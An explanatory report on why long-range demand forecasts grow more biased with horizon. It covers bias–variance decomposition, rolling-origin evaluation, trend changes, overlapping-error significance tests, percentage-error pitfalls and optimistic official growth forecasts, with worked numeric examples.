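# Why long-range demand forecasts become more biased with distance, and how to handle changes in trend

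## What forecast bias is and how to measure it at each horizon

A demand forecast is an estimate of how much of a product or service people will use at some future date. Electricity companies, water utilities, airports and manufacturers need them years ahead because the plants and networks they build take years to finish and decades to pay off. In electricity, forecasters call demand "load" and measure it either as the energy used over a period or as the peak at one moment. A long-range forecast usually extends a past trend. The forecaster estimates a growth rate from past data, sometimes also using figures on population, income or prices, and applies it to future years.

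Long-range demand forecasts have larger errors the further ahead they look. Part of the increase comes from ordinary uncertainty, which makes forecasts too high about as often as too low. But when demand's growth rate changes and the forecaster keeps using the old one, the forecasts miss in the same direction year after year, and by more at longer horizons. Planners can hold a reserve against errors in both directions, but if their forecasts are always too high, they keep building for demand that doesn't appear. To tell the two kinds of error apart, an analyst needs a few definitions and a careful way to score past forecasts.

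### Errors, bias and variance

The forecast origin is the date on which someone makes a forecast, and the forecast uses no data from after that date. The horizon, written h, is the time between the origin and the date the forecast is for. A forecast made at the end of 2020 for the end of 2025 has a horizon of five years.

In this report, forecast error is forecast minus actual, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) instead subtracts the forecast from the actual, as many statisticians do. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which convention each source uses, since the same number can mean that the forecast was too high or too low.

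Bias is the average signed error at a given horizon. Variance is the average squared distance of the errors from their own mean, so it measures scatter and ignores direction. Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, and it combines the two. Write e for an error and b for the bias. Then e = b + (e − b), and squaring gives

e² = b² + 2b(e − b) + (e − b)².

Now average over many forecasts. The middle term disappears, because the distances e − b average to zero by the definition of b. What remains is

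mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose three forecasts for four years ahead turned out 60, 90 and 120 units too high. Their mean error is 90, so the squared bias is 8,100. The errors differ from that mean by −30, 0 and 30, so their variance is (900 + 0 + 900)/3 = 600. The mean squared error is (3,600 + 8,100 + 14,400)/3 = 8,700, which is the sum of the squared bias and the variance. Many evaluations report its square root, about 93, but that figure alone doesn't reveal bias, because forecasts that missed by 93 in alternating directions would score the same with no bias. Hewamalage and colleagues also note that a forecast can be very accurate and still overestimate more often than it underestimates, which may matter a good deal to a business. Measuring bias therefore requires keeping the sign of each error.

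### The running example

Most of the arithmetic uses one invented series. Demand was 560 units ten years ago, grew by 50 a year for eight years to 960, then grew by 20 a year for two years to reach 1,000 at the forecast origin. Quarterly readings, in the same yearly units, scatter around this path with a standard deviation of 15. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, about two-thirds of the readings lie within 15 units of the path and about 95% lie within 30.

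A forecaster who expects growth of 50 units a year will predict demand of 1,200 in four years' time, while one who expects 20 will predict 1,080. The ten-year average growth of 44 units a year gives a prediction of 1,176. The choice of growth rate depends largely on the estimation window, the stretch of past data to which the forecaster fits the model. Noise makes the choice harder, because in a single quarter the old trend adds 12.5 units and the new one 5, and the difference of 7.5 is only half the standard deviation of the noise.

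### Outliers, level shifts and slope changes

An outlier is an unusual value, or a short run of them, after which the series returns to its former path. A level shift is a lasting jump up or down that leaves the growth rate unchanged. A slope change, or trend change point, is a date at which the growth rate changes and stays changed. Level shifts and slope changes are both structural breaks, the general term for lasting changes in the process behind the data. Here is each of the three in a series that had been growing by 50 a year.

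| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 560 | 610 | 660 | 710 | 760 | 810 |
| Outlier | 560 | 610 | 600 | 710 | 760 | 810 |
| Level shift | 560 | 610 | 600 | 650 | 700 | 750 |
| Slope change | 560 | 610 | 630 | 650 | 670 | 690 |

A forecaster who starts from year 2 and adds 50 a year will be wrong in all three cases. The outlier gives errors of 60, 0, 0 and 0. The level shift gives an error of 60 every year. The slope change gives errors of 30, 60, 90 and 120, and is the only case where the error grows with distance.

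In year 3 the outlier and the level shift look identical, since both readings are 600, but they call for opposite responses. Adding 50 to the latest reading gives a year 4 forecast of 650, which is exactly right after the level shift and 60 too low after the outlier. The slope change is the hardest of the three to notice in year 3, because demand is only 30 below the old path, or two standard deviations of the quarterly noise in the running example. But it will cause the largest errors in a long forecast.

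### Forecasts and projections

Some published figures that look like forecasts are projections. A forecast is a judgement about what will happen, while a projection is a calculation of what would happen under stated assumptions. A very common assumption is that laws and policies stay as they are.

The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes two-year forecasts every month and long-term projections in its annual outlook. For most of the 11 cases in the *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), the modellers considered only laws and regulations in force by December 2025 and projected results to 2050. They also renamed the central case from "Reference case" to "Counterfactual Baseline", without changing how they construct it, because readers had often mistaken it for the agency's preferred or most likely outcome.

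Assuming that policy won't change can produce one-sided errors even when the model works as intended. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), a comparison of old projections with later events, gives two examples. New laws in the United States have generally reduced energy intensity, the energy needed per unit of economic output, so projections under existing law have typically overestimated energy intensity. The projections also assumed that tax credits for wind and solar power would expire on schedule, but Congress extended them several times, so the projections for renewables were too low.

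The policy assumption may not explain all of a one-sided record. EIA's projections of total energy use ran above the actual figures across successive editions, and EIA also lists slower economic growth after 2008, the pandemic and a long shift towards less energy-intensive activity as causes. An analyst can separate these causes only by rerunning the old model with the policies that legislators actually adopted. A company that planned on the projection as though it were a forecast bears the full error whatever the cause, so it makes sense to measure the full signed error before debating what caused it.

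### Rolling-origin evaluation

A single past forecast gives only one error at each horizon, and that error may be due entirely to the year in which the forecast started. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021), in *The future of forecasting competitions*, warn that a single time window may not represent the whole series, and they list this as a drawback of M5, a large 2020 contest in forecasting retail sales. The usual remedy is rolling-origin evaluation, which repeats the forecast from many past starting dates, or origins, using only the data available at each.

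1. Choose a past origin and freeze the data as people knew them on that date, before later revisions.
2. Fit the model to the estimation window. The window can expand as the origin moves forward, or keep a fixed length and drop its oldest data.
3. Forecast every horizon of interest.
4. When the actual values are in, compute forecast minus actual and file each error, with its sign, under its horizon.
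5. Move the origin forward and repeat. Then average the errors at each horizon separately.

Most of the difficulty is in the first step. The frozen data can include later information without anyone noticing, a problem known as data leakage. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of smoothing the whole series before splitting it. In the running example, a three-year centred average of demand is (910 + 960 + 980)/3 = 950 at the point where growth slowed, and 910 the year before. The last increment is now 40 instead of 50, so a third of the slowdown is in the data before it has happened. A forecast from this origin will look better than any that a forecaster could have made at the time.

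The same rule applies to explanatory variables. Makridakis and colleagues point out that a test of a wind-power model may use the weather forecast available at the time, but not the weather that followed. Similarly, a test of a ten-year demand forecast should use the economic forecast available at the forecast origin. Using the economic growth that later occurred would instead measure how well the model would do with perfect foresight about the economy.

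Data revisions also affect the actual values that forecasts are compared with. EIA notes that some of its old projections do not match the historical series because the agency updated the history after the modellers' cutoff date. Part of the apparent error then comes from a change in how the data were counted. No solution is perfect, but the analyst has to decide beforehand which version of a figure counts as the actual and apply that choice to every forecast origin.

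Rolling the origin can change which forecasting method looks best. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) compared short-range forecasts of particulate air pollution. With a single split into training and test periods, XGBoost, a machine-learning method, looked better at every horizon than a persistence forecast, which sets all future values equal to the last observed one. With monthly rolling origins, XGBoost lost its consistent advantage at short horizons, and SARIMA, a much older seasonal statistical model, beat it at all seven horizons. These results don't show which method suits demand, but they are a reason to distrust any ranking based on one origin.

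A rolling-origin evaluation can only include breaks that have already happened, which matters a great deal for trends. Hewamalage and colleagues judge that if a structural break lies beyond the available data, even this procedure will "grossly underestimate" the error to come. Suppose we ran it on the example series after eight years of steady increases, just before growth slowed. Noise aside, every past forecast that added 50 a year would have zero error at every horizon, but the next one would be badly wrong.

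### Twelve errors from one event

The forecaster now keeps adding 50 a year to the latest level, and we score forecasts from three yearly origins: two years before growth fell to 20, one year before, and the date of the fall. The table leaves out the noise, and we assume that growth stays at 20 after the fall.

| Origin | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before growth fell | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
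| One year before | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Zero years before | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Mean error | 10 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Squared bias | 100 | 900 | 3,600 | 8,100 |
| Variance | 200 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Mean squared error | 300 | 1,500 | 4,200 | 8,700 |

For example, demand at the first origin was 860, so the forecast for four years later was 1,060, while actual demand was 1,000. Each year that a forecast extends past the change in trend adds 30 to its error, which is the difference between the old and new annual growth. Bias accounts for a third of the mean squared error at one year ahead and 93% at four years.

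The forecaster in the running example cannot yet fill in the whole table. Growth slowed only two years ago, and three of the twelve errors, at horizon 4 from the second origin and horizons 3 and 4 from the third, are for dates still to come. With the nine errors available today, the means by horizon are 10, 30, 45 and 60. The missing errors are among the largest because the forecasts that started closest to the change have not yet reached their longest horizons. After a recent slope change, a rolling evaluation therefore tends to understate the bias at the horizons where it is greatest.

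Even the full table is weak evidence that this forecaster habitually overestimates. Nine of the twelve errors are positive, none are negative, and the mean error rises steadily with the horizon. But although the table covers three origins and four horizons, all nine positive errors come from the same slowdown. Without it, all twelve errors would be zero.

Statisticians call this difficulty overlap. Four-year forecasts made in consecutive years have three years in common, so a surprise in any of those years affects both errors. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) states that, under its model, two errors are independent when the intervals from forecast date to target date do not overlap. Otherwise the errors typically depend on each other and form clusters. In trend forecasts, errors can share a cause even when the intervals do not overlap. A forecaster who kept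 adding 50 a year after the slowdown would be 30 too high at horizon 1 in each of the first three years. Those intervals do not overlap, but all three errors occur because the forecaster never revised the growth rate.

### What overlap does to significance tests

A significance test for bias calculates how likely a mean error at least as far from zero as the observed one would be if the true bias were zero. The usual t-statistic divides the mean error by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the errors divided by the square root of their number. This formula for the standard error assumes that the errors are uncorrelated with one another.

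The errors from a single slowdown can look like strong evidence of a lasting bias if they are treated as independent. At horizon 4 the errors are 60, 90 and 120, with a mean of 90, a sample standard deviation of 30 and a standard error of 30/√3, or 17.3. The t-statistic is 5.2. With three independent observations, a value that large would arise by chance about 3.5 times in 100, so the result would pass the customary 5% threshold. Pooling all twelve errors makes the evidence look stronger still. The t-statistic is then 4.2, which would arise by chance less than twice in a thousand with twelve independent observations.

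A simple case shows how much overlapping errors distort the ordinary t-statistic for the mean error. Suppose each year brings an independent surprise, and the error at horizon h is the sum of h of them. The errors of two forecasts made k years apart then have a correlation of 1 − k/h, as long as k is less than h. Over a long run of yearly forecasts, these correlations make the variance of the mean error about h times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. The t-statistic is therefore too large by a factor of about √h. At a four-year horizon that factor is 2, and twenty overlapping errors give about as precise an estimate of the mean as five independent ones.

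*Inference in Long-Horizon Regressions*, a Federal Reserve discussion paper by Hjalmarsson, derives the same factor for a related problem, testing whether a slow-moving variable predicts stock returns over several years. There, dividing the ordinary t-statistic by the square root of the horizon corrects for the overlap, and the correction becomes exact as the sample grows. At horizon 4 in the table, it would cut the t-statistic from 5.2 to 2.6, which is no longer significant at the 5% level with so few observations. This is only a rough guide, because three origins are a very small sample and a slope change differs from a run of independent yearly surprises.

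Statisticians more often use standard errors that allow for correlation between neighbouring errors. Hjalmarsson cautions that these tend to perform poorly in small samples when the overlap is heavy. In the paper's simulations, the power of such tests depends on the length of the data relative to the horizon. Going from 20 years of data and a five-year horizon to 40 years and a ten-year horizon does not increase power, because both give four separate spans.

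Comparisons between methods have the same problem. The standard Diebold–Mariano test uses the average difference between the losses of two sets of forecasts, such as their squared errors. According to *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024), the test "may be seriously misleading" when that difference is strongly correlated over time. It can find differences that don't exist or miss real ones. The paper identifies comparisons with naive benchmarks as a common case. Comparing a long-range trend forecast with a persistence forecast is one example, and a single change of slope can decide the result, depending on when it occurs.

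It helps to report, next to each mean error, how many non-overlapping spans and how many distinct changes of trend the record contains. The record behind the table above contains only one change of trend.

### Why pooling horizons hides the pattern

The twelve errors in the table average 47.5, but this average doesn't describe the bias at any single horizon. It is nearly five times the bias at one year and about half the bias at four, and it would have been different if the analyst had scored six horizons instead of four. Hewamalage and colleagues give a more general reason not to mix horizons. Short-term fluctuations may dominate a forecast one step ahead, while only trend and season may matter hundreds of steps ahead, so the two forecasts can differ in how accurate they can be and in which methods work best.

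In real forecasts, the sign of the bias can change as the horizon lengthens. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, tested the bank's forecasts separately at each horizon. Converted to forecast minus actual, the mean errors for economic growth were −0.54, −0.23 and −0.28 percentage points at horizons of zero, one and two quarters, then +0.50 and +0.33 at three and four. The forecasts were therefore too low on average up to two quarters ahead, but too high at three and four. Pooling all 169 errors gives a mean of about −0.14, which would wrongly suggest that the longer forecasts were also slightly too low. Only the two positive means were statistically significant at the 5% level, and the cautions about small samples apply to them because the longer horizons had just 24 and 25 errors.

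Seong and Lee also give a statistical reason not to pool horizons. Errors for the same target period tend to have the same sign at every horizon, so each added row contributes less information than an independent observation would.

Even when errors are measured separately for each horizon, they can cancel out over time. For inflation, the mean error was not significantly different from zero at any horizon, but the errors at a given horizon kept the same sign for long stretches. Seong and Lee split the forecasts by whether inflation was below or above the bank's target at the time. Forecasts one quarter and three quarters ahead were too high when inflation was below target and too low when it was above, and these errors offset each other in the average. The same would happen to a trend forecaster if demand growth slowed in one decade and sped up in the next. The mean error could be near zero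 after ten years of forecasts that were too high and ten years of forecasts that were too low. A plot of the signed errors in date order, with one line for each horizon, shows this pattern.

### How percentage errors mislead

Analysts like percentage errors because they allow comparison between a large utility and a small one, but they have several defects for studying bias. The first is that analysts often drop the sign. Earlier editions of the EIA's retrospective, for example, concentrated on absolute percentage differences. An average absolute error of 5% doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high, too low or a mixture.

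Percentage error also depends on the level of demand. An error of 60 units is 10.7% of demand when demand is 560 and 6% when it is 1,000, so a forecaster whose bias in units never changed would seem to improve as demand grew. Percentage errors are also asymmetric. A forecast of 1,100 against an actual 1,000 is 10% too high, but if the two numbers are swapped, the forecast is 9.1% too low. For a quantity that cannot be negative, an underestimate can never exceed 100%, while an overestimate has no upper limit. Choosing a method by its average absolute percentage error therefore favours low forecasts.

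A popular fix divides by the average of the forecast and the actual value instead. Hewamalage and colleagues consider this arguably even less symmetric. With an actual value of 1,000, a forecast of 1,100 has an error of 9.5% and a forecast of 900 has an error of 10.5%. This version therefore slightly favours forecasts that are too high, which is a drawback when studying overestimation.

Measuring error as a percentage of the level also makes a wrong growth rate look small. In the first year after the slowdown, the forecast is 1,010 and the actual is 980, an error of 3% that many planners would accept. But forecast growth is 50 and actual growth is 20, so the forecast is two and a half times the actual. Because a long forecast extends the growth rate, the error in growth is a more useful warning than the error in the level.

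Makridakis and colleagues report that specialists now generally prefer relative and scaled errors, which compare a forecast with a simple benchmark, while percentage errors still dominate in practice. The benchmark must have the same horizon as the forecast. At four years ahead, the trend forecasts in the table missed by 90 on average. A common form of scaling divides this by the average one-year error in the earlier data of a persistence forecast, which assumes no growth. That error was 50, so the ratio is 1.8, which makes the trend forecasts look much worse than assuming no growth. But persistence forecasts for four years ahead, made from the same three origins, would have missed by 110 on average and would all have been too low. Dividing by 110 instead gives 0.82, so the trend forecasts were better. A single series seldom needs scaling. A planner can compare the signed mean error at each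 horizon, in units of demand, with the capacity of a power station.

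## How errors compound when the trend does not change

Forecast errors grow with distance even when demand keeps the same underlying growth rate. A four-year forecast covers four years of growth, and each year adds an error. Zarnowitz (1967), in *Time Span of Forecasts and Predictive Accuracy*, worked out the arithmetic for American economic forecasts. The error in the total change is the sum of the errors in each period's change, so the mean errors add up. The variances add up too, along with the covariances, which measure how far errors in different periods rise and fall together.

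Suppose a forecaster overestimates growth by b units a year on average, and each year also brings an independent surprise with variance σ². At horizon h,

bias = hb, variance = hσ², standard deviation = σ√h.

The bias grows in proportion to the horizon, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the horizon, so even a bias that is too small to notice at first will eventually exceed the standard deviation. The two are equal when h = σ²/b². If b is 5 and σ is 15, the bias is a third of the standard deviation after one year and equal to it after nine.

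Some of the forecasts that Zarnowitz examined come close to this pattern. One set underpredicted the rise in gross national product by an average of $5.8 billion over six months and $11.9 billion over twelve. Another underpredicted it by $6.6 billion and $13.4 billion. The sets contained only 11 and 5 forecasts, but in both the average miss in the second half-year was almost the same as in the first. Across all the sets, Zarnowitz found that the error per period did not regularly increase with distance. Longer forecasts were worse mainly because they covered more periods. Most of them were also too low, so a bias that grows with the horizon can be pessimistic.

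### A growth rate estimated from past changes

In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the true growth rate. In a random walk with drift, each year's change is a constant μ plus an independent surprise with mean zero and variance σ², and each surprise permanently shifts the level. The natural estimate of μ is the average of the last T yearly changes. It equals μ plus the average of the T surprises in those years, so its variance is σ²/T.

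The forecast adds h times the estimated growth to the latest level. Its error is

h × (estimated growth − μ) − (sum of the next h surprises).

The first part has variance h²σ²/T and the second has variance hσ². The past surprises are independent of the future ones, so the two variances add:

error variance = hσ² + h²σ²/T = hσ²(1 + h/T).

When the forecast horizon h equals the number of years of data T, uncertainty about the growth rate adds as much to the error variance as all future surprises combined. In a forecast twenty years ahead from ten years of data, two-thirds of the error variance comes from estimating the growth rate.

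Only a longer history makes the estimate of the trend more precise, provided that growth was the same throughout. More frequent readings do not help. The average yearly change is the last level minus the first, divided by the number of years, T, so quarterly readings in between do not affect it.

### A fitted straight line

The forecaster may instead believe that demand follows a fixed line and that each reading departs from it by independent noise. For example, an unusually cold winter might raise one reading without affecting later ones. Growth errors in successive periods then partly cancel out, because a high reading raises measured growth in one period and lowers it in the next.

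Fit a line by least squares to n equally spaced readings and extend it h periods past the last one. The error has three independent parts: the noise in the future reading, the error in the line's height at the middle of the data, and the error in its slope multiplied by the distance from the middle. Adding their variances gives

error variance = σ²(1 + 1/n + d²/S),

where d = h + (n − 1)/2 is the distance from the middle of the data to the forecast date, and S = n(n² − 1)/12 is the sum of the squared distances of the readings from the middle.

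In the running example, suppose the forecaster fits a line to 32 quarterly readings from the eight years of steady growth, with noise of 15 units. For a forecast four years ahead, h = 16 quarters, d = 31.5 and S = 2,728. The variance of the forecast error is 225 × (1 + 0.031 + 0.364), or about 314, and the standard deviation is 17.7. Even ten years ahead, the standard deviation is only 22, because the noise never accumulates and the forecaster can estimate the slope to within about 1.1 units a year from 32 readings.

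That precision depends on the assumption about the noise. If the yearly surprises were permanent, with the same standard deviation of 15, the growth rate estimated from eight yearly changes would have a standard error of 5.3 units a year, and a ten-year forecast would have a standard deviation of 71. Eight years of data will often fit both assumptions about equally well, so a forecaster can easily underestimate the uncertainty by a factor of three.

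### A slope that wanders

Both of those models keep the growth rate fixed. Now let the growth rate itself take a small random step each year, with mean zero and variance q. A step in the first year affects growth in all h years of the forecast, a step in the second year affects h − 1 of them, and a step in the last year affects only one. Even if the forecaster knows the starting level and slope exactly, the error variance is

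q × (1² + 2² + … + h²) = q × h(h + 1)(2h + 1)/6.

At a long horizon h, steps in the slope add roughly qh³/3 to the variance of the forecast error, where q is the variance of each step. Doubling the horizon from five years to ten multiplies this added variance by 7, and the factor approaches 8 at longer horizons. Permanent surprises in the level add variance in proportion to h, an uncertain starting slope in proportion to h², and later steps in the slope in proportion to about h³. A real series can have all three, and the slope steps will eventually add the most variance even if they are small.

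The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast error in units of demand. The last row uses slope steps with a standard deviation of 5 units a year and no other noise.

| | 1 year | 4 years | 8 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line fitted to 32 quarterly readings | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Random walk, growth estimated from 8 yearly changes | 16 | 37 | 60 | 71 |
| Wandering slope, starting slope known | 5 | 27 | 71 | 98 |

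None of these forecasts is biased on average over many possible histories, but a forecaster has only one. If the estimated growth rate is 5 units a year too high, forecasts from that origin are expected to be too high at every horizon, by 50 units at ten years. Next year's estimate will share seven of its eight yearly changes with this year's, so it will probably be too high as well. In a short record, ordinary estimation error can therefore look the same as a lasting bias. One large step in a wandering slope has a similar effect, as the slowdown in the running example did.

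### Error size in forecasts for 966 companies

Kim, McCarthy and Lee (2026), in *Forecasting Revenue with Its Customer-Base Drivers*, measured how forecast errors grew, using weekly card purchases by about 2.3 million people in the United States from 966 companies in 25 industries. They fitted their models to data from January 2017 to March 2019 and forecast the next 11 months. Their main model, a neural network, predicts new customers, repeat orders per customer and average order value for the coming week, then uses those predictions as inputs for the week after.

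They scored the forecasts over the first quarter, then the first two quarters, then the first three, and finally all 11 months. The average error rose each time, for all three components and for sales. Over the full period, it was 15.5% for total weekly sales, compared with 22.1% for the strongest of the established customer-base models in the main comparison. Each score also includes the earlier, easier quarters, so the cumulative averages understate how much worse the forecasts were in the later quarters.

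These figures measure the size of the errors, not bias, because Kim and colleagues averaged absolute percentage errors, which don't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. The study also uses only one forecast origin, so the third quarter ahead is October to December for every company. Some of the increase may come from holiday sales being harder to forecast.

In a side comparison of 223 publicly listed companies, the model's average error was 4.6% one quarter ahead, 4.8% two quarters ahead and 5.6% three quarters ahead. These errors are much lower than the 15.5% partly because they are for quarterly totals, where weekly errors can cancel out. Kim and colleagues had also removed the 10% of companies with the largest gaps between the model's errors and those of stock analysts.

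Companies with more volatile sales were much harder to forecast, as the factor σ² in the formulas would suggest. Kim and colleagues sorted the companies by expected difficulty, using only data from before the forecast. The average error was 29% for the easiest third and 83% for the hardest when predicting weekly sales to each group of customers who first bought in the same week. The hardest companies tended to be smaller and have more volatile sales.

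### A wrong growth rate compounds

Bias needs no change in the trend if the forecaster had the wrong growth rate from the start. When the forecast grows by a fraction f each year and actual demand grows by a, the relative error after h years is

((1 + f)/(1 + a))^h − 1.

Suppose demand is 1,000 today, the forecast growth rate is 3% and the true rate is 1%.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
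| Forecast at 3% | 1,159 | 1,344 | 1,806 |
| Actual at 1% | 1,051 | 1,105 | 1,220 |
| Error in units | 108 | 239 | 586 |
| Error as a share of actual demand | 10% | 22% | 48% |

A forecaster who added a fixed 30 units a year when actual growth was 10 would be too high by 100 units after 5 years, 200 after 10 and 400 after 20. Compounding adds little to the error in the first five years, but by year 20 it makes the error almost 50% larger.

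Compounding also creates a bias when the growth forecasts are right on average. Suppose demand starts at 1,000 and true growth is 3% a year, but half the forecasters expect 1% and half expect 5%. After twenty years their forecasts are 1,220 and 2,653, which average 1,937, while actual demand is 1,806. The average forecast is 7% too high because the high forecasts overshoot by more than the low ones undershoot.

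### Converting logarithms back to levels

Many forecasters model the logarithm of demand because steady percentage growth then becomes a straight line. They take the exponential of the forecast to convert it back to units of demand, and this step can bias the result.

Suppose the logarithm of future demand is normally distributed with mean m and variance v. Then e^m is the median of demand, the value with an even chance of being too high or too low. The mean, e^(m + v/2), is larger because an increase in the logarithm raises demand by more units than an equal decrease lowers it. Using e^m to estimate mean demand therefore gives a value that is too low.

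In this example, demand starts at 1,000 and its logarithm grows by an average of 0.02 a year, with independent, permanent yearly surprises that have a standard deviation of 0.05. After ten years, the variance of log demand is v = 10 × 0.05² = 0.025. Median demand is 1,000 × e^0.2 = 1,221, and mean demand is 1,221 × e^0.0125 = 1,237. The simple conversion, which exponentiates the log forecast, gives the median, so it is about 15 units, or 1.2%, below the mean. For a new product with the same growth but a standard deviation of 0.2, v would be 0.4, the mean would be 1,492, and the simple conversion would be 18% too low.

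Those figures assume that the forecaster knows the growth rate. An estimated growth rate pushes the average forecast up, for the same reason that the mix of optimists and pessimists did. With the growth rate estimated from T yearly changes, the ratio of the average forecast to the average outcome, starting from the same level, is

e^((hσ²/2) × (h/T − 1)).

The simple conversion is too low on average when T is longer than the horizon and too high when T is shorter. When the two are equal, the biases cancel exactly. In the example with surprises of 0.05, a ten-year forecast is 0.6% too low on average if it is based on twenty years of changes, and 1.3% too high if it is based on five. Multiplying by e^(v/2), the textbook correction, would raise the 1.3% bias to 2.5%.

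For a large utility's demand, these effects are small compared with the 22% error from a wrong growth rate. The forecaster still has to choose between the mean and the median and state which one is published. Mean forecasts of regional demand add up to the mean for total demand, but median forecasts generally do not add up to the median for the total.

### Iterated and direct forecasts

A forecaster can use a model that predicts one year ahead to forecast further by iteration, feeding the first year's prediction back in to get the second year's, and so on. A direct forecast instead uses a separate model for each horizon, fitted to past readings that far apart. Iteration carries any flaw in the one-year model into every later year, so direct forecasts seem safer at long range.

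Suppose a company's yearly growth has two parts that contribute equally to its variance. One moves slowly, keeping 90% of its distance from its mean each year, and the other is noise that does not carry over to the next year. A model that predicts next year's growth from only the latest figure would estimate that 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of any deviation from the mean survives the year. Iterating that model over four years leaves 0.45⁴, or 4%, of the deviation. But on average 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or 33%, remains after four years, which a direct model, fitted to growth four years ahead, would estimate. If growth is now 20 units above its mean, the iterated forecast for year four is 0.8 units above the mean and the direct forecast is 6.6.

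The iterated growth forecasts are then too low when growth is fast and too high when it is slow. As with the Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts, these errors offset each other in the mean error, so it does not reveal the pattern.

When the one-year model is correct, though, iteration usually does better because it uses the data more efficiently. Twenty yearly growth figures provide 19 pairs one year apart but only 16 pairs four years apart, and the errors of the four-year pairs overlap. The direct method also estimates a new set of coefficients for each horizon, so noise in those estimates alone can make its forecasts jump from one year to the next.

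Published results on forecasting software give limited guidance. *Forking-Sequences* (Potosnak, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) reports that tools which predict many horizons together have become the default, partly to reduce the accumulation of errors. But its reported gains come from comparing two ways of training such tools, so they do not show whether either would beat iteration. In the 966-company study, an LSTM neural network fed its predictions back in week by week, as the main model did, but its accuracy fell more steeply at long horizons. How much error accumulates evidently depends on the model as well as on iteration.

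Neither method is always better, so a planner has to compare them in a rolling-origin evaluation, which will contain few independent spans. Direct forecasts can also be biased if growth was different for most of the past. In the running example, the seven overlapping four-year changes in ten years of data average 187 units, while iterating the average yearly change of 44 gives 176. The direct forecast is higher because most four-year spans include at most one of the recent slower years. If growth stayed at 20 units a year, demand would rise by only 80.

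### Optimistic economic inputs

A demand model can correctly describe how demand responds to the economy and still produce biased forecasts if the economic forecasts it uses are biased. Many demand forecasters rely on official projections of gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, and those projections have often been too high.

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, the growth forecasts were too high by 0.4 percentage points one year ahead, 1.1 points two years ahead and 1.8 points three years ahead. If each figure is the error in a single year's growth, they add up to a GDP forecast about 3.3% too high after three years. In a country where each 1% of GDP adds 0.8% to electricity demand, the demand forecast would then be about 2.6% too high,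 even if the electricity model were correct.

Frankel noted that the absolute size of errors should grow with the horizon even for ideal forecasts. This does not explain why the average signed error also rises, and Frankel suggested that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. Governments had a motive for optimism, since an optimistic forecast let them postpone tax rises and spending cuts. The bias was larger in booms and in euro countries bound by a deficit limit. Chile, which had insulated its official forecasts from political pressure, underestimated growth by 0.8 points at one year.

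The size of the rise, from 0.4 to 1.8 points, is less certain than its direction. Fewer countries published forecasts for the longer horizons. In Frankel's analysis of how growth errors affect budgets, the number of observations fell from 367 at one year to 175 at three, and the number of countries fell from 33 to 28. Some of the increase could reflect a different mix of countries and years. Also, 26 of the 33 countries were European, and a single international recession can make many of their forecasts too high at once.

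Forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) show a similar pattern, although the IMF has no national budget to defend. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found little bias in the IMF's short-term growth forecasts, but those for two to five years ahead tended to be too high. *Growth* (Ho and Mauro, 2014) likewise found that the IMF's optimism increased with the horizon. The paper also found that long-term forecasts by IMF and World Bank staff were more optimistic than past international experience warranted. Forecasters often expected countries that had recently grown fast to continue doing so, which can produce an upward bias without any political motive.

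More recent data suggest that the problem has persisted in at least some countries. Gaudin, Harnoys-Vannier and Kessler, in *How Do Debt Forecasts Get Wrong?*, studied 605 IMF and World Bank debt analyses for low-income countries from 2013 to 2024. Five years out, the forecasts underestimated public debt by an average of 10% of GDP. The largest cause was underestimated budget deficits, followed by overestimated growth. Some of the error came from the pandemic, a shock that no forecaster could reasonably have included.

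Other official forecasters have done better. CBO, the budget office of the US Congress, reports average errors close to zero for most of its forecasts of output growth. It also finds that its two-year forecasts are, on the whole, no more accurate than its five-year ones. For a planner, though, the same error in the yearly growth rate produces a larger error in the level of output after five years than after two.

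The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is Britain's official economic forecaster. Its *Forecast evaluation report June 2026* (2026) compares forecasts for the financial year 2024–25 made one, two and five years ahead. In the summary, the OBR attributes much of the difference between forecast and outcome to unexpected shocks, above all the jump in energy prices in 2022. The errors in the three forecasts reflect too many of the same events to reveal a lasting bias, because all three are for the same year.

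A demand planner can check an official growth forecast against the country's own recent average growth. Celasun and colleagues found that, for horizons of two to five years, the recent average was a more accurate forecast than the IMF's in up to half of countries. This check takes little effort, but the recent average will itself be too high if growth has just slowed.

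## How a change in trend creates a growing bias

A change in the growth rate biases long forecasts in one direction, while uncertainty about a steady rate makes them scatter more widely. The size of the bias depends on whether the change comes after the forecast origin, when it can't yet appear in the data, or shortly before, when the data include it but the fitted model gives it little weight.

### Events after the origin

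Suppose the forecaster knows the exact level and growth rate of demand at the forecast origin, and something lowers demand c years later. Let A be the size of a drop in demand and δ the size of a fall in yearly growth. For percentage growth, let f be the old rate and a the new one. Ignoring noise, the errors are as follows.

| Event c years after the origin | Error at horizon h |
|---|---|
| Outlier | A when h = c, otherwise 0 |
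| Level shift | A from year c onwards |
| Slope change | δ(h − c) after year c |
| Change in percentage growth | ((1 + f)/(1 + a))^(h − c) − 1, as a share of actual demand |

The error from a slope change grows linearly from the time of the change, not from the forecast origin. If yearly growth drops by 30 units two years after the origin, the error is 0 at two years, 90 at five and 240 at ten. Doubling the horizon from five years to ten therefore multiplies the error by about 2.7.

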